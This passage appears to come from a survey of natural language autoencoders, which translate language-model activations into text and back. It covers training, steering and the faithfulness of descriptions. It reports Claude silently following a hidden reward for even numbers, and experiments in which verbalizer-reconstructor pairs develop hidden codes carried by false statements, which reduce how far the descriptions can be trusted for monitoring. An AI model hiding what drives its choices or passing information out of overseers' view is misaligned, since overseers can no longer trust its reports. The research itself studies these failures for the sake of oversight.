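On six yes-or-no classification tasks, Chalnev compared linear probes with a language model that answered from the descriptions. The probes were more accurate on all six. They judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly in 88.5% of cases, compared with 72.5% from the descriptions. On identifying a text's language, the probes scored 99.5%, while answers from the descriptions scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. Adding other languages to the training data raised the description-based score to 78.5%. Some advantage for the probes would be expected, since each was trained on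 labelled examples of its task, but the gaps show that the descriptions left out information that was easy to read from the activations.

NLAs did even worse on arithmetic. Chalnev took the activation just after expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and looked for the answer in the description. When the answer had two digits, none of 50 descriptions contained it. They mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the problem. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time, so the failure was in translating the activations into language. Kantamneni, who helped lead the Anthropic project, agrees that NLAs handle numbers poorly.

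### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA requires three copies of the same language model (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). One copy, the target model, stays fixed and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. For the Claude models, the activations usually came from about two thirds of the way through the network.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector in four or five short pieces of text. The researchers replace one token's embedding in the prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. They suggest making the inserted vector longer than about 75% of the activations at that layer, which is far longer than an ordinary embedding. They suspect that this length helps the vector pass through the early layers almost unchanged. This would fit the earlier explanation of steering with huge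 coefficients, that each layer adds very little compared with the vector already there.

The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short prompt and produces a vector r at the last token. A learned matrix A and a constant vector b then turn this into the reconstruction:

ĥ = A r + b

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this last step is necessary because r is the state of a model that has just read a description, while the activation h is the state of a model that has read the original text.

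Training failed when both models started as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Training had apparently given the two models a shared code that people could not read, as could happen in the example with swapped labels.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

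The prompt for these summaries asks Claude for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the last token. For one text about Korean history, which breaks off partway through the word "Joseon", Claude's summary includes the need to complete the dynasty's name, the cabinet meeting that is about to follow, and the formal chronicle style.

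Claude sees only the text, so its summaries contain assumptions about what a model would be thinking. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases and observes that the summaries' style persists through later training. To reduce the problem, they mostly used web-like text instead of conversations, so that Claude had no assistant's motives to speculate about. The warm start also means that NLAs still depend partly on labels. These labels are guesses that later training can improve, but they determine what kinds of things the descriptions mention.

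### Training on reconstruction

After the warm start, training repeats three steps.

1. Take a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each.
2. Adjust the reconstructor by one step of gradient descent, so that it rebuilds the activations more accurately from these descriptions.
3. Adjust the verbalizer by one step of reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors become more likely.

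The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output consists of words. A small change in its weights slightly changes the probability of each word, but a chosen word either stays the same or is replaced by another, so gradients from the reconstruction error cannot pass back through the text. For their open models, the team uses GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely.

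In practice, the reward is the negative logarithm of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the verbalizer's warm-started version:

penalty = β × average of log [V(z) / V₀(z)]

V(z) is the probability the current verbalizer gives to a description, V₀(z) is the probability the warm-started verbalizer would give it, and β is a constant. This average is called the KL divergence. A description that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The warm-started verbalizer would give a string of garbled tokens a tiny probability, so the current verbalizer would incur a large penalty for using it. The team finds that the penalty keeps the text fluent, though writing quality still declines during training.

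The logarithm matters less. The team introduced it because Gemma 3 produces a few activations of extreme length, whose errors would have dominated the reward. Scaling all activations to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training took longer, but the writing was better at the same FVE.

The verbalizer could also earn a high reward by repeating the input text. The reconstructor is a modified copy of the target, so reading the same text would put it in nearly the same state. NLA descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. They can't copy the whole input, however, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. Describing some of the model's processing may be a better use of this limited space, but the team warns that stronger training could still push NLAs towards copying.

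### Reconstruction scores and costs

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Other developers have trained their own. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a small one for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The pseudonymous developer ceselder released *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* for a much larger Qwen model.

| Target model | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Trained by |
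|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.38 | 0.71 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 | ceselder |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.63 | Vitenko |

These scores can't be used to rank the NLAs, because they come from different layers and texts. An NLA can also score much lower on kinds of text missing from its training data. Vitenko's NLA had an FVE of 0.63 on new web pages and chats but only 0.30 on the model's own reasoning about mathematics.

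For Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or about 576 processor-hours. The activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 needed 90 processor-hours. Further gains also take increasingly more training, since FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds about as much as going from 100 to 200.

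Longer training doesn't improve every kind of information in the descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed twelve training runs on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. In the first 100 steps, scores rose sharply on all their tests. After that, descriptions became steadily better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but worse at naming techniques the model might be using to solve a mathematics problem and at indicating when a book was written. Reconstruction improved throughout. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may have dropped these details to make room for others that help more with rebuilding the vector.

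They also gave the verbalizer more input. The standard version receives the activation from one layer at one position, but a concept injected at layer 12 was easier to recover from the activation at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24, where they had trained the NLA. Their improved version receives activations from 28 layers, plus a weighted average of those at earlier positions. A short final training phase also rewards true claims about the text. The improved version beat the standard one on most tests, even though its reconstructor still rebuilds only the activation at layer 24.

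### Steering by editing a description

The reconstructor is useful beyond training, because it turns any description into a vector in the target's activation space. To steer the target, researchers change some words in a description z to get an edited version z′, rebuild both, and subtract:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The coefficient α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At α = 0.5, it is half as long.

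Activation addition also subtracts two vectors, but they come from running the model on two prompts, so the result includes incidental differences between the prompts, such as spelling. An edited description can change one statement and leave the rest as it was. It can also specify a state that would be hard to produce with a short prompt, such as planning to end the next line with a certain word. In both methods, subtraction helps by removing whatever the two vectors share, which for an NLA includes any error the reconstructor makes on both descriptions.

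Activation addition is much easier to set up than a reconstructor. It gets a vector at every layer from two short runs of the model, while a reconstructor needs a lot of compute to train and works at only one layer. HyperSteer also turns descriptions into vectors, but it learned from the responses its vectors should produce, whereas the reconstructor learned from real activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested edited descriptions on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before Claude had started the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting vector at the line break only.

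With a strong enough vector, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In one new line, the man's hunger was like that of "a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so some of the failures on Opus may be due to the choice of layer. Other possible explanations are that planning is spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

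The rhyme experiment has another possible explanation. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector might make Claude more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it was planning. The team's next experiment avoided this problem. They asked Claude for a random odd number, but a system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions.

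The researchers edited the description at the end of the line of code to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They averaged the vectors from five such descriptions and added the average at that one token. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and all its answers were still numbers.

Neither "reward" nor "penalty" refers to a number, so the vector must have affected something Claude uses to choose its answer. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme example provides that the description captured a belief Claude was using. But a random vector is a weak comparison, and a vector made by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's would have been a better one. Claude's behaviour in this setting was also fragile, since it depended on the size of the reward and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

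### One reusable vector from many edits

Vitenko made the missing comparison in a different setting. Models that reason at length often stop to check their work with a paragraph beginning "Wait", even when the answer is already right. Vitenko found 35 such points in one of Qwen3's solutions. At each, the NLA's description ended with a prediction of what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced this with a prediction that the model would continue its solution, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and averaged the 35 differences.

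In a test of single edits, the content of the edit affected how often the model expressed doubt. Just before a paragraph beginning "Wait", the model expressed doubt in that paragraph 96.5% of the time. Adding the vector from one edited description lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit that predicted doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%.

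Vitenko then added the averaged vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, and compared this with two other methods. One used a difference-of-means vector, computed from 297 solutions by subtracting the model's average activation before "Wait" paragraphs from its average before ordinary ones. The other was an instruction to be concise. The table shows how many tokens each method saved and how many percentage points accuracy fell, on school-level problems that the model had reliably solved and on the harder MATH-500 set.

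| Method | Tokens saved, easy | Accuracy, easy | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descriptions | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Difference of means | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Instruction to be concise | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |

The vector from edited descriptions shortened the reasoning most but also reduced accuracy most, so these figures don't show that it is the better choice. Some of the loss probably came from steering too strongly. On 400 other MATH problems, steering at half the strength still reduced token use by 29.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. SEAL, a published method that derives its vector by comparing average activations in different kinds of paragraph, reduced token use by 18.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. At least in this comparison, editing descriptions gave a better vector than averaging activations.

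The vector from edited descriptions lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points at every model size Vitenko tried. Some of the checks it suppressed may have been necessary.

Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer contributes anything here. One test would be to write two texts by hand, one predicting doubt and one predicting progress, and give them directly to the reconstructor. If the resulting vector worked equally well, the experiment would support the reconstructor as a forward map but provide little evidence about whether the descriptions are accurate.

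The reconstructor may not work on every kind of text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave it short labels for SAE features and compared the results with the features' directions. The match was almost always very poor. They suspect a flaw in the approach. One possible flaw is that the reconstructor was trained on descriptions several paragraphs long. Another is that it was trained to return whole activations. An SAE feature is only one part of an activation, so even a good reconstruction of a text about weddings could point in a quite different direction from the wedding feature. Subtracting two reconstructions, as in the steering experiments, would remove some of this mismatch.

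### How NLAs differ from sparse autoencoders

SAEs and NLAs both compress an activation and try to rebuild it, but an SAE compresses it into a list of feature strengths and an NLA into ordinary English. An SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends, so its output can leave out a concept that has no feature. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, lack features for many of London's boroughs. An NLA can name any borough its verbalizer has learned, though it may name the wrong one.

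Sentences can also express relations that a list of features may leave out, such as who bit whom. Nobody has to label thousands of features first, and other language models can search and summarise the descriptions. Reading them still takes judgement, because a single description often mixes useful statements with contradictory or false ones.

NLAs seem to work better than SAEs on vectors that are not ordinary activations, such as steering vectors, which SAEs can misdescribe. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four NLAs on vectors like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", taken from about 30,000 analogies. Between 80 and 87% of the descriptions mentioned the expected answer, such as "queen", and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

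The verbalizer might have recognised "king" and guessed "queen" by association. To test this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked only at analogies where the verbalizer never mentioned the answer when given the activation for the third word, here "king". When given the combined vector, it still mentioned the answer in 77 to 82% of descriptions. None of the NLAs had trained on combined vectors.

NLAs also did well on steering vectors in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). A language model had to pick each vector's concept from ten candidates, and it was much more accurate with NLA descriptions than with J-lens lists.

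An SAE takes far less compute to use. It reads an activation with one matrix multiplication, while an NLA has to generate about 500 tokens with a full language model. Describing every position in a 10,000-token text means generating about 5 million tokens, and the team considers NLAs impractical beyond roughly that length. Training can take fewer resources, as with *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, for which ceselder trained only small LoRA additions to the weights instead of two complete models, but this does not shorten the descriptions.

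An SAE's output is also much easier to trace back to the activation. The strength of a feature is a simple calculation on the activation, and one can remove that feature's contribution and measure the effect. An NLA does not show which part of the activation led to which statement. The verbalizer can also make its own inferences. If it recognises a mathematics problem, it might work out the answer and report it, whether or not the target model had done so. The same flexibility may let it read information that linear methods miss, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the verbalizer read a statement from the activation or inferred it.

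### Towards general models of activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see NLAs as a first step towards "activation language models", which would translate freely between text and activations. The reading half would train on many tasks at once, such as answering questions about activations and predicting the results of interventions. The writing half would turn descriptions into steering vectors and probes. Ideally, a researcher could ask what a steering vector would do and get a sensible answer without running the experiment.

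In a first attempt at combining tasks, the team finetuned verbalizers to answer questions, using the data from LatentQA. The resulting oracles did better than one made directly from Claude Opus 4.6, so learning to describe activations evidently gives a model some general skill at reading them. But more NLA training did not always help, and sometimes the verbalizer from the warm start made a better oracle than one that had gone through reinforcement learning. Training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation was often about as effective as NLA training, and it was simpler and took less compute. Rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10%.

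## Whether accurate reconstruction makes a description true (2026)

A high FVE means that the reconstructor can rebuild most of an activation from its description, but the description can still be false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a text explaining that Jonn Hart is a stage name for Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description correctly says that the text mentions somebody's real full name, but gives that name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. Few texts discuss a person's real name like this, so the description probably narrows down the activation considerably even with the wrong names.

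FVE also scores a description as a whole, while a reader usually wants to know whether one particular statement is true.

### Tests by the method's developers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first looked for hidden codes, which would let a description carry information to the reconstructor that a human reader would miss. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. If information had been hidden in particular words or in the order of the points, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements or compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but both changes also remove readable information, so this is not clear evidence of a code.

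*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for a released NLA for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A separate model rewrote the NLA's descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2% as far as swapping in the description of a different conversation, while shuffling the words moved it 15% as far. About one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and these rewrites could not be identified by reading the text.

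However, a false claim is still false after it is paraphrased. If a verbalizer had swapped "weddings" and "shipping", as in the earlier made-up example, the French words would be swapped too. Rewording can expose a code that depends on exact wording, but it may not expose one that depends on consistently false statements.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found, in small artificial experiments, that a verbalizer and reconstructor can develop a code in which false statements carry information about the activation. Every text filled the slots of a fixed template, so Dingeto knew the correct description of each activation. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer filled some slots with false values that the reconstructor still used to reconstruct the activation. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor trained separately from that verbalizer, the share of claims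 in these slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false values had acquired a meaning that worked only for the original pair. These toy models give little evidence of how common such codes are in large NLAs, but they show that descriptions in fluent English can contain them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how often descriptions are false by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-like text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and checked each against the text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or details, and most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

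The team also deleted one claim at a time and measured the reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy on individual texts for the reconstructor to be a reliable check on any single claim.

The researchers also compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Repetition is a useful rule of thumb, but it is far from independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer can produce the same error at each of them.

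Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. All of these checks tested claims about the input text, and none tested whether a claim about the model's reasoning was true.

### Starting from false descriptions

Before reinforcement learning, an NLA learns to imitate summaries written by Claude. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much the final descriptions depend on these summaries. They trained several NLAs for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Anthropic's released code, changing only what Claude wrote.

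In one run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", chosen because Qwen presumably has no such opinion. The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, but the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning.

In another run, they worked affectionate metaphors about Carthage into the summaries, which made the metaphors harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two descriptions in a thousand contained the word "Carthage", neither with any affection, and one of them was about Carthage College.

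The researchers then asked Claude to make its summaries implausible throughout. To compare an NLA trained on these summaries with one trained on ordinary summaries, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

| | Ordinary summaries | Implausible summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
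| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left a tenfold gap in plausibility. It also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less plausible than they were after the warm start.

The Carthage runs help explain this. A sentence that appears in every description takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information, so reinforcement learning removes it. A false statement that changes with the text, like the swapped "weddings" and "shipping", can be informative, so reinforcement learning won't necessarily remove it.

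Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything implausible, so the result doesn't show that an entirely false description can reconstruct an activation well. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. An accurate account of the last few words may therefore be enough for most of the score. The rest might come from the invented details, if Claude tends to invent similar ones for similar texts.

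These experiments used one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training setup. Zhang and Turner acknowledge that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the implausible NLA. A higher FVE is therefore weak evidence that one NLA is more truthful than another.

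### More information and more false claims

Lek and colleagues separately measured how informative, well supported and well written descriptions are. They trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), and tested them every 100 training steps. A language model judged the descriptions, using different information for each quality.

The usefulness test had the judge answer questions about a text from the description alone. Some questions were about the text's topic, tense or sentiment. For others, the judge had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

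A description could do well on many of these questions just by naming the topic, so the team also built pairs of similar texts with different answers. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share all their words, but they give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. The researchers computed

separation = log [p(correct answer, own description) / p(correct answer, other text's description)]

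A description that mentions only that a book was lent scores 0. During training, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. This means that using the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable at first, and three to eleven times as probable later.

Most of this increase came from the denominator, because descriptions of the other text misled the judge more, as expected when descriptions become more specific. But the correct description also became more helpful in itself, so the descriptions did gain information.

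To test support, the judge received the source text and split the description into claims. The share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose with FVE, by up to 11 percentage points depending on the model. The number of writing defects, such as contradictions and repetitions, also rose. Lek and colleagues combined both kinds of problem into an index, which had correlations with FVE of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be strongly correlated, so these correlations show less than their size suggests.

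It isn't clear why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of false claims. They studied Claude models, while Lek and colleagues used much smaller models and a different measure, which counts every claim about the source that the text neither states nor implies, including reasonable guesses. If training makes descriptions more specific, it could add unsupported details without making outright errors much more common. The decline that Zhang and Turner saw in Qwen suggests the increase in small models is real. Applying both measures throughout a single training run would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

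Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Given the NLAs' descriptions, the judge chose the right continuation in 97 to 99% of cases, but 76 to 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. A description can evidently help identify what comes next even when most of its claims are unreliable.

### Changing one claim at a time

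A person who uses an NLA for oversight may need to choose between two descriptions of the same activation that differ in only one important claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Kevin Denamganaï, tests whether the reconstructor can be used to make this choice. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the test selects the description whose vector has the higher cosine similarity with the real activation.

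This test is lenient in some respects. The reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, so it should decode the verbalizer's descriptions as well as any reader could. It also has the real activation for comparison, which a human reader couldn't interpret.

For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the original description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The original won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change one, two or four claims in each description while keeping everything else nearly the same, and used only versions whose meaning had clearly changed. The original won 56 to 64% of comparisons against these versions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When only one claim was changed, it won 60% (95% confidence interval 47 to 73%).

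For example, one description correctly stated that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The averages below show how much such changes affect the reconstruction.

| Change to the description | Increase in the angle between reconstruction and activation |
|---|---|
| One false claim | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78° |
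| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

The original reconstructions were already about 22° from the real activations. By this measure, a true description in different words scores much worse than a false one in almost the same words.

The experiment probably makes the NLA look worse than it is, because it treats the verbalizer's original description as true and the altered one as false. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted by the text. If the original claim was false, the test compared two false statements, and we should expect a result close to chance. Restricting the test to claims that the conversation confirms would remove this problem.

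Dingeto's audit works whether or not the original claims are true. It changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released NLA for the same model. It scored each reconstruction by its cosine, rescaled so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect reconstruction. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a small threshold. The original descriptions scored 0.84, and between 1.6% and 4.2% of the claims were grounded, depending on the threshold.

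These percentages are lower bounds because the audit often misses information that is present. In a control where the activations were known to contain a topic, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. Another control still supports the general conclusion, since paraphrasing left the score mostly intact while masking the content words made it fall sharply. The score seems to depend much more on the overall subject than on any specific fact.

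Small effects on reconstruction also produce a weak training signal. Reinforcement learning compares several descriptions of the same activation, and those descriptions differ in many ways. If one false name changes the error by a few hundredths of a degree, other differences will usually determine which description gets the higher reward.

Winning all 320 comparisons may not require much insight into the model either. Denamganaï cites an analysis by Audrey Anurin, who found that released NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's descriptions, though this lost the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A rough summary of a conversation is enough to distinguish it from 39 others, which makes text inversion a plausible explanation here too.

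### Identifying a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld make a more general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguishing the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone. If so, removing the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged.

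Suppose we replace that claim with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score might fall, but only because the new words move the rebuilt vector away from the original. Another false claim that produced the same rebuilt vector as the true one would score just as well, because the score depends only on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

The results from deleting claims fit this account. Related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, which makes sense if reconstruction depends on closeness. True claims would then help most only because they tend to be closest. Šekrst and Geld point out that the deleted claims were all about the input, so the experiment did not test any claim about what an activation does.

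Unlike reconstruction, intervention tests a description by changing the model's activations and checking whether its output changes as the description predicts. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before Claude answered "Austin". Replacing it with a feature for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". If the feature had played some other role, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

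One objection is that NLAs have passed tests like this. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme that Claude wrote, and editing "reward" to "penalty" changed its choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments support the descriptions only because the researchers steered the model and observed its output. The reconstruction score involves neither step. They add that the vector in the second experiment may have affected Claude much as a written statement that even numbers are penalised would. In that case, the result would not show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

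The reply is right about the score, but the edits still show that the reconstructor turns at least some words into vectors with roughly the expected effects, so these words are not arbitrary labels. The edits don't show whether the verbalizer was right to use the original words, because a reconstructor could produce a good vector for "mouse" even if the description had been wrong about the rabbit.

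Psychologists have faced a similar problem. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of the choice. Researchers often have no such record for checking an NLA's claims about a model's reasoning.

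Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report identifying and characterising claims separately, and publish the error rate for claims that can be checked. Claims about what an activation does would count as hypotheses until they passed an intervention test, with stricter requirements when a mistake would have serious consequences. The reconstructor makes part of this testing easier. One can edit a claim and see whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. Many claims would probably fail at the first step, because single claims affect the reconstruction so little.

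### What squared error cannot reward

Reconstruction also has the opposite flaw, in that it may give no reward to a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to be any of four vectors.

right = (1, 0)        left = (−1, 0)        up = (0, 1)        down = (0, −1)

Suppose the activation is "right" and the verbalizer describes it as "horizontal". The description is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to return one vector of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when the activation is "right" and 4 when it is "left", an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four possible activations, which also average 2. No other guess does better in either case, so the description does not reduce the average error.

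The reason is that squared error depends only on the average of the vectors that fit a description. For vectors of length 1, the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2 × (length of the average vector)

"Right" and "left" cancel to (0, 0), and so do all four vectors together. Real activations will rarely cancel so perfectly, but including information that barely changes the average will earn almost no reward.

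Lek and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. In their example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction and turns (1, 0) into (0.55, 0.5). From the noisy copy alone, "right" has a probability of 51% and "up" has 44%, so the best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. If the description adds that the vector is horizontal, the probability of "right" rises to 96%, the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.008.

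Their method, Flow-NLA, applies this to real activations. It mixes a rescaled activation x with random noise ε,

xₜ = a x + b ε        with a² + b² = 1

and the reconstructor uses the description z to work out which part of xₜ is noise. The verbalizer's reward is

R = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, z)‖² dλ        with λ = log(a²/b²)

where ε̂ is the estimated noise and λ runs from −8, almost pure noise, to 8, almost no noise. With very little noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without reading the description. With almost pure noise, only the average vector matters, as in an ordinary NLA. About 96% of the differences in reward between competing descriptions came from the middle of the range, with λ between −4 and 4. In the example with four vectors, the word "horizontal" now earns about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for halving the number of possibilities.

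The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that the same team trained. The classification score is the judge's accuracy on questions about the source text, and the behaviour score is how well the judge predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model | Method | Classification | Behaviour | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
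|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Ordinary NLA | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, 8B | Ordinary NLA | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims on all three models, though most claims were still unsupported. The four-vector example does not explain the improvement, because it concerns true information that goes unrewarded, and Flow-NLA can still reward a false statement that helps remove noise. The new reward may not account for the whole improvement, because the team also changed other parts of the training, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent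 reconstructors.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding verbalizers for grounded claims, but this mostly changed how they packed claims into sentences and did not make more of them grounded. Another attempt trained the target model so that its activations moved closer to their own reconstructions. This erased information that probes had previously been able to read. The remaining approach, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen information easy to read. Linear probes train alongside the model, and the total loss is

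loss = next-token loss + w × probe loss

where w sets how much readability counts. The probes might learn, for example, whether each of 64 chosen words has appeared recently in the text. The correct answers come from the text itself, so there is no verbalizer with which the model could develop a private code. After training, Dingeto fits new probes to check that the information is really there.

In the artificial experiments, new probes recovered the chosen information perfectly in all five runs, and the next-token loss rose by only 0.001. NLAs trained on these models described that information almost without error, and no codes made of false statements appeared.

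The results for Pythia with 160 million parameters were more mixed, because the probes were far more reliable than the descriptions. New probes for the 64 words reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without RECAP. RECAP increased the loss by about 0.01, or 1% in perplexity, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But of the words that a newly trained verbalizer mentioned, only 44% had appeared in the relevant part of the text, compared with 6% without RECAP.

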